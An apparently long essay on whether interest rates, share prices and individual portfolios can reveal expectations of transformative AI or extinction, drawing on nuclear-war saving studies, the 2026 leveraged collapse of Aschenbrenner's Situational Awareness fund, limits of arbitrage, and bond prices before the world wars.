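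Chow and colleagues cite this as evidence that people invest more when they expect to live longer. But the participants didn't change their expectations about their own survival, either two weeks or a year later, and the published version, *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviours* (2024), confirms this. They became more optimistic about other people's survival. Ciancio and colleagues suspect that they bought tools and animals because they expected their relatives to live longer and benefit. If so, the study may be more relevant to extinction than to an individual's early death, because extinction would also kill the heirs people save for. This explanation is a guess, however, and buying a few animals is very different from saving for retirement.

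People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are less likely to finish college. That is a strong reaction, because they can still expect to live to about 60, which leaves time for most of a working life. But illness may disrupt their careers long before it kills them, and a degree is a different kind of investment from a bond.

Fear of nuclear war comes closest to fear of AI, because both concern a catastrophe that would kill many people at once. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), the economist Joel Slemrod tested how the nuclear threat had affected American saving since 1948. Using two measures of fear, he found that people saved less when the threat seemed greater.

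Slemrod (1988), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, then compared 20 rich countries between 1981 and 1984. Gallup had asked people to rate the chance of a world war within ten years. Private saving was 4.1 percentage points lower where the share of people who put the chance at 50 percent or more was 10 points higher, after allowing for income growth, age structure, public pensions and how many older men still worked.

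That effect is implausibly large. If a tenth of the population went from saving 15 percent of their income to saving nothing, the national saving rate would fall by only 1.5 points. The estimate also depends on giving large countries more weight. When Slemrod weighted every country equally, it fell to about 2.2 points and could easily have been due to chance.

Surveys of individuals avoid some of these problems. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving, even after adjusting for income, background and personality. A gloomy or impulsive person might still both fear war and spend freely, and no survey can fully rule this out. But the direction of the correlation is informative, because people who feared a war they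 expected to survive should have saved more.

Even so, people changed their saving less than their stated beliefs would suggest. Between 1981 and 1984, more than half of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was at least 50 percent. Most thought such a war would be nuclear, and in some surveys as many as 60 percent rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. Yet the US private saving rate in those years was 9.6 percent, about the same as in Sweden and France, where far fewer people expected a war.

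## How have investors who acted on these expectations fared?

Few people have bet as much money on transformative AI arriving soon as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, an essay arguing that AI able to do most cognitive work could arrive by about 2027. He also started a hedge fund, Situational Awareness, to bet on this forecast. He put almost all of his own money into the fund, according to a Fortune profile (Goldman, 2025).

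Aschenbrenner comes from the circles that Cowen criticizes, though Cowen's grant program funded him when he was 17. He co-founded the effective altruism chapter at Columbia University and then worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems far smarter than people. But his fund bet on a boom. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if markets priced in human-level AI tomorrow, "you could maybe make 100x". A former OpenAI researcher told Goldman that some people who worry about extinction think he sold out.

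### Long power and memory, short software

According to the essay, AI's growth depends on physical supplies, above all electricity and computing power. The fund therefore mostly avoided the companies that build AI models and invested in their suppliers. *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026) reports that its largest disclosed holding early in 2026 was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells. The fund also owned shares in the cloud company CoreWeave and in several Bitcoin miners that were turning their sites into AI data centers. It shorted software companies that it expected AI to hurt.

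At the end of March 2026, the fund also held put options on shares worth $8.46 billion, mostly in chip companies such as Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD. They made up 62 percent of the value reported in its quarterly filing, according to *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026). One analyst thought Aschenbrenner "may have just called the top". But American funds must report the value of the shares an option covers, which can be many times what the option cost, so the filing doesn't show how much the fund spent on the puts. The fund still owned plenty of AI infrastructure, so the puts look more like insurance against a fall in the most expensive AI shares than a bet that AI would disappoint.

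Between April and June, the fund reduced the puts it held as insurance on Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD, and raised its holdings in two memory-chip makers, SanDisk and Micron, to about 11 billion dollars, as Zhang reports in *爆仓前最后一个月，“AI股神”加仓美光、闪迪*. Those holdings were about a quarter of the fund's net assets. By June 30 the fund had gained 439 percent for the year after fees, according to SpotGamma's *Anatomy of a Margin Call* (2026).

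### How falling prices force a borrower to sell

Much of that gain came from buying shares with borrowed money (leverage). Suppose a fund has $100 of its own, borrows $200 and buys $300 of shares. If the shares rise 20 percent, the fund gains $60 on its $100.

If the shares fall 20 percent, they are worth 240 dollars and the fund still owes 200, so only 40 dollars are its own. Suppose the bank requires the fund to own at least 20 percent of the shares' value. With 40 dollars of its own, the fund can then hold only 200 dollars of shares, so it has to sell 40 dollars' worth to repay part of the loan. If the fund is large, its sales push the price down again. The table assumes that each round of sales lowers the price by another 10 percent.

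| What happens | Shares held | Debt | Fund's own money | Shares it must now sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $300 | $200 | $100 | – |
| Prices fall 20% | $240 | $200 | $40 | $40 |
| Its sales lower prices 10% | $180 | $160 | $20 | $80 |
| Its sales lower prices another 10% | $90 | $80 | $10 | $40 |

The share price is now 35 percent below where it began, and the fund has lost 90 percent of its money. After the last sale it holds shares worth 50 dollars and owes 40. If the price then rises to twice its original level, the fund ends with about 114 dollars. Someone who had put the same initial 100 dollars into the shares without borrowing would have 200.

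This fund had time to sell. If the price instead drops 35 percent overnight, the shares are worth 195 dollars, less than the debt of 200, and nothing is left. The next table, which leaves out interest, shows what happens to investors who each start with 100 dollars and correctly predict that the price will double, but face such a drop first.

| Borrowed at the start | Own money after the 35% drop | Own money once the price has doubled from its original level |
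|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $65 | $200 |
| $50 | $47.50 | $250 |
| $100 | $30 | $300 |
| $200 | −$5 | Nothing, because the bank has sold the shares |

An investor who borrows L dollars for each dollar of their own loses all their own money if their investments fall by 1/(1 + L). That is a fall of 50 percent if they borrow one dollar, 33 percent if they borrow two and 25 percent if they borrow three.

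### July 2026

Situational Awareness borrowed roughly $3 for each dollar of its own, according to The Next Web's *Situational Awareness ran two auctions at once*, which retells a Wall Street Journal reconstruction. In mid-July, cheap open models from China unsettled investors in AI shares. Traders also worried that data center spending was bringing in too little revenue. Over the month, SanDisk fell 47 percent, Bloom Energy 31 percent and Micron 29 percent.

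The fund's short sales did not limit its losses as they should have, because they relied on the same view of AI as its purchases. It had bet that shares in AI suppliers would rise and shares in software companies would fall. When investors lost confidence in AI, the suppliers' shares fell and those of software companies such as Adobe and Figma rose, so the fund lost money on both its purchases and its short sales.

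The banks that lend to hedge funds send their clients summaries of how much such funds are borrowing, and from July's summaries other traders suspected that a large investor was in trouble. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that rivals worked out which shares Aschenbrenner owned and sold them short, expecting that he would have to sell too. The banks demanded more collateral, he sold shares to raise it, and the sales lowered prices further. In a letter seen by Reuters, he compared this to a bank run, "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability" (Sen and Saini, 2026).

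On July 29 the fund offered part of its stake in Anthropic to a handful of investors at a 20 percent discount and gave them 12 hours to decide. It couldn't hold an open auction because Anthropic had to approve any buyer of its shares, which weren't yet listed. Overnight, the hedge fund Citadel agreed instead to buy most of the fund's publicly traded holdings at about 10 percent below their market prices. The two sides signed about 20 minutes before trading began.

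Situational Awareness had owned about 16 billion dollars of public shares, according to Dunya News' *Citadel steps in to rescue AI-focused hedge fund after massive losses* (2026). The discount alone may therefore have cost it more than a billion dollars. Selling at the bottom probably cost more, since CoreWeave rose 47 percent and SanDisk 33 percent within five trading days, according to The Daily Upside's *Citadel's Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational's Distressed Book* (2026). The rescue itself helped prices recover by removing a forced seller, but the fund no longer shared in the gains.

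The published figures for the fund's size and borrowing are hard to reconcile. Kim, who writes the newsletter Key Context, notes that CNBC put the fund's capital at 45 billion dollars in early July, while the Wall Street Journal reported 20 billion a month earlier. A fund that held four dollars of shares for each dollar of capital would have lost everything if those shares fell by 25 percent, and the fund's main holdings fell further than that. Either the borrowing applied to only part of the portfolio, or the fund had sold many of its shares before the worst days.

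### A fund that nearly failed and was still up 88.5 percent

The fund lost 67 percent in July and 65 percent over the whole third quarter, but it was still up 88.5 percent for the year through September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. Both are true because of how large the earlier gain was. A dollar invested on January 1 had grown to 5.39 dollars by the end of June, and

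5.39 × 0.35 ≈ 1.89

A dollar invested on July 1 had shrunk to 35 cents, and it would need to gain 186 percent to recover.

Many of the fund's investors therefore did worse than its return for the year suggests. Someone who invested $1 million in January and another $3 million at the start of July would have lost about $1.1 million by the end of September. The trading firm Jane Street said its stake was flat for the year at the end of July, according to *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026). The fund was still up about 80 percent at that point, so Jane Street had probably added money during the year.

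The fund's record does not prove that markets had underestimated AI. A heavily leveraged fund with a few large holdings in a rising sector will sometimes gain 400 percent in half a year by luck. Funds that do so become famous, while similar funds that failed in their first year get much less attention. The fund's filings are still better evidence than most investors' own accounts, because they showed many of its positions before anyone knew how those positions would turn out.

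The case is stronger evidence about the size of bets. In *Damodaran on Situational Awareness*, Knab (2026) reports that the finance professor Aswath Damodaran blames conviction for the concentration and borrowing that can turn bad months into ruin. Merton's formula gives an idea of how large a shareholding conviction can justify. Suppose an investor with log utility expects AI shares to beat cash by 40 percentage points a year, which is extraordinarily optimistic, with a volatility of 60 percent. Their best holding is 0.40/0.60², or about 1.1 dollars of shares for each dollar of savings. To justify holding 4 dollars, they would have to expect AI shares to beat cash by 144 points a year. The formula assumes that the investor can adjust the position smoothly as prices move, which Aschenbrenner couldn't do in July, so if anything it overstates how much an investor should borrow.

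### The rebuilding

In his July letter, Aschenbrenner told investors that all the borrowing was gone. Yang reports in *67%暴跌后卷土重来* that Aschenbrenner returned to public markets in September with options he paid for in full. Paying in full removes the risk of a margin call, but he still has to be right before the options expire.

By the end of September the fund had again built up AI holdings, including more than 440 million dollars' worth of SharonAI, an Australian cloud company. SharonAI then fell 58 percent in October and another 11 percent by the middle of November, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. It isn't public whether the fund kept the whole position, but if it did, it lost about 275 million dollars, less than 3 percent of its more than 10 billion. The 88.5 percent gain doesn't include October or November. Beren (2026),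 in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter*, warns against reading too much into the smaller holdings in the September filing, because the filing leaves out much of what the fund owns.

In November Aschenbrenner was discussing a relaunch, informally called "Situational Awareness 2.0". Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reports that it might include borrowing from banks again and raising new money in 2027, but that he hadn't decided on either. The fund had grown to about 30 employees and was looking for a chief risk officer. Its most valuable asset may be its stake in Anthropic, which it failed to sell during the crisis and which was worth an estimated $5 billion shortly before the company listed. American regulators have asked banks for information about the fund's trading. *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational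 Awareness* (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026) points out that such an inquiry doesn't mean the regulators suspect the fund of anything.

### Nvidia, with and without a loan

Ordinary investors who expected AI to be important had the simpler option of buying Nvidia shares and waiting. People worried about AI gave Yglesias this advice. A share cost about 15 dollars, adjusted for a later split, at the start of January 2023, shortly before Chow and colleagues published their essay on interest rates. By the end of March 2026 it cost about 174 dollars, nearly 12 times as much.

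Even this trade would have ruined some people who borrowed to make it. Nvidia lost about two thirds of its value between November 2021 and October 2022. Someone who bought at the 2021 peak with only their own money had about five times their investment by March 2026, but someone who borrowed a dollar for each of their own would have lost everything before ChatGPT was released.

Nobody knows how many people bought Nvidia early because they were worried about AI. Those early buyers have good reason to mention it, while people who chose Intel in 2021 or waited for a better price mostly keep quiet. Krishnan noted that a gain on Nvidia is not evidence that AI is dangerous.

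### Bets that AI would go badly

There are far fewer examples of people betting that AI would do harm. The closest is Situational Awareness's short position in software companies, which the fund expected to lose business to AI. The fund still expected the AI boom to continue, and the short position lost money in July.

Most of the prominent bets against AI shares come from people who think AI is overrated. Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, disclosed in November 2025 that he held puts on 5 million shares of the software company Palantir. The puts gave him the right to sell the shares at 50 dollars each until 2027. Shortly before the disclosure, the shares had traded above 180 dollars. Burry said on X that he had paid 9.2 million dollars for the puts, not the 912 million reported in the press, which was the value of the shares. Cowen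 recommends much the same kind of trade to people who fear AI.

The traders who sold Situational Awareness's holdings short in July took much more risk. Those who bought the shares back before Citadel stepped in did well. Anyone who was still short $100 of CoreWeave a week later had lost $47, even if they were right that the company was overvalued.

In February 2026, the S&P 500 fell about 1 percent on the first trading day after Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. In this memo, written as if from the future, AI pushes American unemployment above 10 percent and the index ends up 38 percent below its peak. If the memo caused the fall, a frightening argument can move prices well before the events it describes. That would support Cowen's view that other investors can come to share a fear while there is still time to profit from it.

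But investors were also reacting to new American tariffs that day, and nobody can say how much of the fall the memo caused. The fall would have made little difference to the owner of a distant put. At unchanged volatility, a 1 percent fall raises the value of the one-year put in the earlier example from 0.32 to about 0.35, while an investor who owns the index loses 1. Even the crisis that Citrini imagined would not have brought the index down to a strike 40 percent below its peak. The memo also described job losses, so it is no guide to how investors would respond to a credible warning of extinction.

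Aschenbrenner himself chose a better precedent. Recalling in his essay how few people had understood the spread of Covid in early 2020, he wrote, "All I could do is buy masks and short the market." The S&P 500 fell by a third within weeks of the first clear evidence. Exchanges stayed open, and people who had bet on the fall survived to collect their profits. Prices then recovered within months, so short sellers had to be right about the timing as well as the disease. Nobody has yet made a comparable profit by predicting an AI disaster, because none on that scale has happened.

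## Can markets price a catastrophe that is years away?

Low interest rates are good evidence about AI only if people who foresee its arrival can profit by pushing rates up. Prices adjust at once, with hardly anyone having to trade, when news is public and everyone reads it the same way. But if only a minority believes something, they have to trade until the price moves, and most will do so only if they expect to make money.

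A bet on a distant event makes money if the event happens and the contract pays, or if other investors come to expect the event and the price moves beforehand. If the event kills everyone, the bet can make money only in the second way. A trader who foresees extinction can therefore profit only if other investors come to expect it too before the trader runs out of money or dies.

### Waiting for others to agree

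Suppose a position costs 2 percent of its size each year in fees and lost interest. Each year there is a 10 percent chance that other investors recognize the danger, which makes the position pay off, and a 5 percent chance that the catastrophe happens. If the catastrophe happens first, the position pays nothing.

One or the other happens at a combined rate of 15 percent a year, so the average wait is 6.7 years and the expected cost is about 13 percent of the position. Recognition comes first two times in three, and the trader collects only then, so the gain at recognition has to exceed 20 percent for the bet to make money on average.

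With c for the yearly cost, λ for the rate of recognition, μ for the rate of catastrophe and G for the gain, the condition is

G × λ/(λ + μ) > c/(λ + μ), which simplifies to G > c/λ

The rate of catastrophe cancels out, because a higher rate reduces the trader's chance of collecting and the time they spend paying in the same proportion. For someone who would keep the money invested anyway, the risk of dying before collecting is no reason to refuse the bet.

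This reason applies to someone who would otherwise spend the money. Suppose the trader has to tie up a stake equal to the size of the position, and the stake earns just enough interest to offset ordinary impatience. The trader then loses the whole stake if the catastrophe comes first, so the gain has to exceed (c + μ)/λ, or 70 percent.

| Rate of recognition per year | Chance that it comes before the catastrophe | Gain needed by someone who would save the money anyway | Gain needed by someone who would otherwise spend it |
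|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 10% | 35% |
| 10% | 67% | 20% | 70% |
| 5% | 50% | 40% | 140% |
| 2% | 29% | 100% | 350% |

A short sale can't gain more than 100 percent, so it isn't worthwhile for anyone at a recognition rate of 2 percent a year. The bet against long inflation-linked bonds gains about 44 percent if yields rise by 3 percentage points. At these costs, it is worthwhile only if the recognition rate is at least 4.5 percent a year for the saver and 16 percent for the spender.

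The averages also hide the chance of a very long wait. In the original example, the trader has a 22 percent chance of seeing neither recognition nor catastrophe within ten years, and will have paid 20 percent by then.

### Is anyone paid to find out?

A reply to the 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum gives the simplest version of the argument about tied-up money. It describes a machine that pays 100 dollars on the day after transformative AI arrives. By then its owner would be either dead or too rich to care, so nobody would want to own it on the last day before the payout. Nobody would buy it a day earlier to resell either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so nobody would buy it today.

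*Arbitrage Chains* (Dow and Gorton, 1993) studies a less extreme version of this problem. Its traders have private information about a distant event but can't hold a position until it happens. They buy only if another informed trader will probably arrive later and push the price up further, so they don't act on their information until the event is close enough. In an ordinary market, the last trader in the chain collects the profit when the event happens, but no trader would survive an extinction to collect it.

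People who expect a catastrophe can still spend more and save less, but even the very rich can't spend enough to affect the world's supply of savings. The forum reply estimates that tens of millions of people would have to change their habits before interest rates moved. On this view, interest rates reflect the beliefs of well-off savers in general more than those of the best-informed traders.

A reader of the appendix on share prices by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that investment firms reward analysts for finding shares that will rise, but don't pay anyone to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1 percent or 10 percent so that a client can decide to spend more. The reader therefore expects markets to be much better at comparing two shares than at setting interest rates.

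The table of recognition rates shows that the trade is a bad one if investors change their minds at only 2 or 3 percent a year. Chow and colleagues are therefore wrong to think that only someone who expects both a sudden takeoff and markets that never anticipate it can refuse the trade.

Krishnan asks why nobody else could be persuaded in time, which is harder to answer. People who write books and lobby governments about the danger presumably think they can persuade others in time, and if they do, their efforts raise the value of the position. They might still reply that voters and lawmakers are easier to persuade than bond traders.

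Other readers of the essay doubted that traders had considered the question at all. A price can reflect only what somebody with money has thought about, and in 2023 few trading firms had any estimate of when transformative AI would arrive. The economists' side replied that a few well-informed traders can set the price even if everyone else is ignorant, because they have the most to gain. That works when they can trade on a large scale and collect their profits soon. A few believers with short positions can't outweigh everybody else in a market worth 17 trillion dollars, unless others start to copy them.

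In 2026, Federal Reserve officials debate how AI will affect interest rates, and funds with billions of dollars trade on AI forecasts, so inattention is now a weaker explanation for why markets might not price in a catastrophe. But nearly all of this attention goes to growth and profits, and it has done little to create paid jobs studying the chance of extinction.

### When informed traders run out of money

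Professional traders face a further difficulty because most of them invest other people's money. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models clients who don't understand a fund's strategy and judge it by its recent results. In one example, with the numbers multiplied by 100, an asset is worth 100 dollars, but pessimistic investors would push its price down to 70. Informed funds buy 20 dollars' worth, which keeps the price at 90.

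Then the pessimism deepens, although nothing about the asset has changed. Without the funds, the price would be 60. If the funds could still invest 20 dollars, they would keep the price at 80. But their holding has lost about 3 dollars, and their clients withdraw a further 20 cents for each dollar lost. That leaves the funds with 16.36 dollars, and the price drops to 76.36. The best-informed funds are selling even though a buyer at that price will earn 31 percent when the asset returns to its true value.

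Shleifer and Vishny think something like this happened to bank shares in 1990 and 1991. Investors who specialized in cheap shares bought bank shares as prices fell, but many lost most of their clients' money and had to sell before prices recovered. Lenders can force such sales faster than clients can, as they did with Situational Awareness in July 2026.

In the model, informed funds have the advantage of knowing that the price will be right by a certain date, even though their clients don't know this. A bet on an AI catastrophe has no such date. Shleifer and Vishny expect professionals to avoid markets where uncertainty takes years to resolve, since a bad year or two can permanently ruin a trader's reputation. For example, buying shares that are cheap relative to the company's assets beat the S&P 500 in only about 60 percent of one-year periods, but did so much more reliably over five years.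 A position that takes almost seven years on average to succeed or fail would be even harder to defend to clients.

These limits help explain why a price could stay wrong for years. They don't stop an individual from spending a little of their own savings on puts, because that person has no clients or lenders to satisfy. But such people are too few, and their positions too small, to correct the price.

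### Why nobody can prove that a price is wrong

To show that a market price is wrong, an economist needs a model of what the right price would be. If the two prices differ, the error may be in the model rather than the market. Every test of market efficiency is therefore also a test of a pricing model. The economist Eugene Fama set out this "joint hypothesis problem" in 1970, and Chow and colleagues acknowledge it.

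The returns on cheap shares show how hard it is to get around this. Fama and his colleague Kenneth French agree with Shleifer and Vishny that these shares have earned more than standard models predict, but the two pairs explain it differently. Fama and French argued in 1992 that the extra return pays investors for a risk the models leave out, roughly that of owning companies in distress. Shleifer and Vishny think investors overpay for fashionable companies because they expect rapid growth to continue.

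The problem is worse with AI. The economists' own model gives too high an interest rate even without transformative AI. And even if such AI did arrive in 2030, the low yields of 2022 wouldn't prove that bond buyers had failed to foresee it. Some may have expected it and wanted savings in case they lost their wages.

Even a contract that insures against a named disaster needs interpreting. In the discussion printed with a paper by the historian Niall Ferguson, the economist Lawrence Summers considered insurance against an American government default. In April 2008 it cost about 0.15 percent of the insured debt per year for ten years. If bondholders lost everything in a default and the insurer always paid, that price would imply a chance of about 1.5 percent over the decade. But suppose the insurer has only a one-third chance of surviving to pay, and bondholders get half their money back. The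 yearly chance is then

0.15% / (1/3 × 1/2) = 0.9%

or about 9 percent over ten years. The same price can thus stand for a negligible risk or a serious one, depending on who will be left to pay.

### Bond prices before the world wars

*Earning from History?* (Ferguson, 2008) is the best available test of how far ahead investors have seen great disasters. It collects prices from the weeks before the First World War. On June 28, 1914, an assassin killed the heir to the Austrian throne, and by August 4 all the main powers were at war. The table gives government bond yields in percent.

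| 1914 | Britain | France | Germany | Austria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 5 | 3.38 | 3.49 | 3.90 | 4.71 |
| July 3 | 3.31 | 3.58 | 3.90 | 4.65 |
| July 17 | 3.29 | 3.62 | 3.92 | 4.94 |
| July 24 | 3.33 | 3.69 | 3.95 | 5.00 |
| July 31 | 3.55 | 3.64 | 4.11 | 5.13 |

Nearly three weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914, yields on British government bonds were lower than before it. Only Austrian bonds had fallen noticeably in price. In the last two weeks of July, British bond prices fell about 7 percent as yields rose, and then the London Stock Exchange closed for five months. By 1920, investors who had kept their British government bonds had lost 46 percent after inflation.

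Ferguson (2005), in *Political Risk and the International Bond Market*, writes that people widely expected a major European war to have drastic effects on markets, but these investors didn't expect the war to happen. Ferguson concludes that the war can't have looked likely in advance, or such well-informed people would have seen it coming, and that historians have made it seem more inevitable than it was.

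That conclusion is right that investors didn't think war was likely, but the prices can't rule out that they saw a modest chance of it. British bonds fell about 9 percent by the end of 1914. If investors expected a loss of that size, a 10 percent chance of war would have lowered the price by 0.9 percent and raised the yield from 3.29 to 3.32 percent. The yield moved by more than that in one quiet week in June, so the prices of July 1914 can't show whether investors put the chance of war at 1 percent or 10 percent. Many people who worry about AI are concerned with probabilities in that same range.

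Investors did much better before the Second World War. They began selling German bonds almost as soon as Hitler took office in January 1933, and French bonds from 1935. Shares in Vickers, a British arms manufacturer, rose fivefold between 1933 and 1936. Money was leaving London more than a year and a half before the war began. Ferguson estimates that investors had priced in the war at least one year, and perhaps as many as three years, ahead. *Using Markets to Measure Pre-War Threat Assessments* (2006) finds that Nordic bond yields also reflected rising fears of war, although historians had long claimed that few people there saw the danger.

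Many investors in the 1930s remembered 1914, and Hitler broke treaties in public. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so this success may not carry over.

Investors foresaw the Second World War but not how to profit from it. They had learned from 1914 to buy American shares and gold. But between September 1939 and May 1945, British shares rose 63 percent, while American shares gained 6 percent in pounds. People who correctly expect transformative AI could similarly misjudge which companies will benefit.

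Prices during the war are harder to interpret. The economist Hélène Rey, commenting on the paper, points out that even German shares rose until 1945. Either German investors expected to win, or controls had cut their market off from the rest of the world. Summers adds that rationing leaves people with little to buy, so they may put money into shares they would not otherwise want.

### Counting the false alarms

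The economist William Nordhaus objected that picking out the wars that happened makes investors look worse at foreseeing war than they were. A fair test would include the many crises that did not lead to war. Rey noted that some of Ferguson's warning signs were present in 2008, when the futures price of copper had risen more than fivefold in five years, but demand from China and India explained the rise better than fear of a world war did.

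Chadefaux (2017), in *Market anticipations of conflict onsets*, used government bond yields to study wars within and between countries from 1816 to 2007 and found that investors tended to underestimate the risk of war. Kapstein, Rexer and Rivera-Triviño (2023), in *Pricing Conflict Risk*, ask whether a sharp fall after violence shows that the earlier price was wrong. A correctly priced bond can also fall sharply. If a bond is worth 100 in peace and 70 in war, and war has a 10 percent chance, the fair price is 97. The bond then falls by 27 if war comes and rises by 3 if it doesn't.

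Bond markets have sometimes predicted the outcome of a civil war years ahead. A government that loses a civil war usually leaves its debts unpaid, so the price of its bonds reflects how likely investors think it is to win. *Predicting Winners in Civil Wars* (Mitchener, Haber and colleagues, 2015) uses these prices to estimate the odds investors gave each side. It reports that markets expected a Communist victory in China three years before it happened, and never gave the American Confederacy much more than a 40 percent chance. Three years is a long horizon for a market, but investors in London or New York expected to be alive whoever won, and they could profit from a correct forecast.

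### Cuba in 1962 and Covid in 2020

The Cuban missile crisis is closer to what worries people about AI. During the crisis, President Kennedy spoke of 200 million dead. He announced on the evening of October 22, 1962, that the Soviet Union had put nuclear missiles in Cuba. American shares had already fallen 1.85 percent that day on rumors, according to the economist Barry Eichengreen, and they fell another 2 percent the next day.

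Ferguson thinks markets reacted mildly partly because the public didn't know how close war was, but mainly because hedging against a nuclear war seemed futile. Rey objects that people who really expected the end of the world should have spent their savings.

Both can be right, because share prices are a poor measure of such a fear. A war that killed everyone would have made dollars as worthless as shares, so investors who feared it had no reason to sell shares for dollars. Spending their savings made more sense, but few people can spend much of their wealth in a week. The fall of almost 4 percent probably reflects fear of a war that investors expected to survive. Chow and colleagues mention research that fits this explanation, which found that companies headquartered in likely target cities did worse during the crisis.

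Investors could have seen Covid coming from public information. China locked down Wuhan on January 23, 2020, but the S&P 500 rose by almost 2 percent over the next four weeks and reached a record on February 19. It then fell about 13 percent by the end of February as outbreaks spread outside Asia. In *1914 and 2020*, Ferguson (2020) compares the pandemic to the First World War because both surprised most people despite many warnings.

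Investors may have been slow to react, or may have reasonably hoped that governments would contain the virus as they had contained SARS in 2003. Either way, prices gave no warning in January, then moved within days once opinion changed. An investor waiting for others to recognize a danger from AI should expect a similarly sudden change.

### What the famous successes have in common

Chow and colleagues defend market efficiency with two cases. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investors seem to have identified the company responsible, the booster rocket maker Morton Thiokol, before anyone had published firm evidence. And when the government announced hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, the share prices of lithium producers rose 461 percent, while those of companies producing other candidate metals stayed flat. The economist Armen Alchian worked out from these prices that the bombs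 used lithium, but his employer, the research institute RAND, suppressed his paper.

In both cases, the facts already existed. Some engineers knew about the rocket's weaknesses and some officials knew what was in the bomb, so information could leak into prices. Traders who guessed correctly could also expect to profit soon. There are no such facts yet about when transformative AI will arrive or whether it will be safe, so nobody has knowledge that could leak.

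Memorable successes are also a poor sample, since people rarely recount the times investors suspected the wrong company. Still, these cases suggest that share prices could quickly show which laboratory was to blame for an AI disaster that people survived. The essay calls for tests of how well markets forecast over longer periods.

### Could a contract on extinction help?

Suppose a prediction market sold a contract that pays one dollar if humanity is extinct by 2036. No buyer could spend the dollar, so the contract should be worth almost nothing whether the chance of extinction is 1 percent or 50 percent.

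The price of a contract that pays if humanity survives would be just as uninformative about the risk of extinction. Someone who sees a 30 percent chance of extinction would pay 30 percent less for the contract than if survival were certain. They would also pay 30 percent less for a safe government bond, because it is equally worthless if everyone dies. The two should therefore cost the same, whatever investors think about extinction.

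A doubter could instead pay the believer in advance, for example by handing over 100 dollars now in return for 200 in ten years if anyone is alive. If both can otherwise earn 3 percent a year, the deal favors the believer if the chance of extinction within ten years is above 33 percent, and the doubter if it is lower. The deal is a loan at about 7 percent annual interest. Interest rates on such loans could partly reflect fear of extinction, but lenders would also charge for the risk that the borrower spends the money and can't repay.

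Traders can collect their winnings if the event is one that people survive, but long dates still distort prices. Suppose an AI disaster has a 2 percent chance of happening within ten years, and a contract that pays one dollar if it happens trades at 4 cents. A trader who sells the contract has to set aside another 96 cents to cover the possible payout. If the market pays no interest, the trader most likely ends up with one dollar after ten years, a gain of about 4 percent. A bond paying 5 percent a year would have returned 63 percent. Traders therefore have little reason to correct the price, and unlikely events can look twice as likely as they are. Paying interest on stakes would largely fix this.

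Chow and colleagues suggest contracts tied to economic growth, such as government bonds whose payments rise with national income. They want markets with plenty of money in them, because forecasting sites without real stakes lack the profit motive that makes prices efficient. These contracts would be more useful than a bet on extinction because investors would be alive to collect. But their prices would understate how likely investors think a boom is. If investors see a 10 percent chance of a boom and expect a dollar to do them half as much good in one, the price implies a chance of only about 5 percent.

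Short-term markets on specific events may be the best of these approaches. Justin Wolfers, another participant in the discussion of Ferguson's paper, had studied a prediction market on whether the United States would go to war with Iraq. He and Eric Zitzewitz found that its prices moved closely with those of far out-of-the-money options. A market on whether Congress will halt the construction of data centers within a year could be used in the same way. If index puts became more expensive whenever a halt looked more likely, the increase would show how much investors expected a halt to hurt share prices.

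### Which forecasts to look for in prices

How much a price can reveal about AI depends on whether a correct trader lives to collect, and how soon.

| Subject of the forecast | Useful horizon | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The company behind a recent accident or breakthrough | Days | Somebody has to know, or be able to work it out |
| A war, law or financial scare that investors expect to survive | Months, sometimes up to about three years | Small chances disappear among other news |
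| The profits of AI companies | Several years | Some buyers want the shares as insurance |
| Much faster growth across the economy | Ten to 30 years, if most investors firmly expect it | People may want savings even in a boom |
| Sudden extinction | None | Nobody collects |

The horizons are rough estimates, and the three-year figure is based on only a handful of wars. Fear of sudden extinction would show up only in how much people save and borrow, and only once a great many savers shared it. Low interest rates are therefore almost no evidence about whether the chance of extinction is 1 percent or 10 percent.

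## Does an ordinary portfolio show that someone does not believe the warning?

Cowen draws conclusions from people's own portfolios as well as from market prices. In August 2026 he suggested that the worriers don't buy puts because, deep down, they don't expect AI to turn out so badly. His argument rests on four assumptions:

1. People who fear AI expect some futures in which a put or a short sale pays.
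2. They could use the money in those futures.
3. The position costs little.
4. People act on what they believe.

Since few of the worriers hold such a position, Cowen concludes that few of them fully believe their own warnings.

Many people who fear AI expect a crash, but some expect a boom that lasts until the catastrophe. Even a person who foresees events correctly may not know what share prices will do. On the economics site Econlib, Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Cowen's at George Mason University, imagines someone who learned in March 2020 what output, unemployment and Covid deaths would be in every country. He doubts that this person could have predicted share prices, which ended the year at a record high in America.

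In another post on Econlib, Caplan points out that market prices may already reflect a forecast. Someone who expects unemployment to fall to 4 percent has no reason to buy shares if other investors expect the same. People who fear AI can't easily defend an ordinary portfolio this way, because most of them think investors are ignoring the danger.

The money would be useful only in a crash that people survive, and distant puts can be too expensive even for a worried investor.

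The weakest assumption is that people act on their beliefs. Most American adults have not written a will, even though they know they will die.

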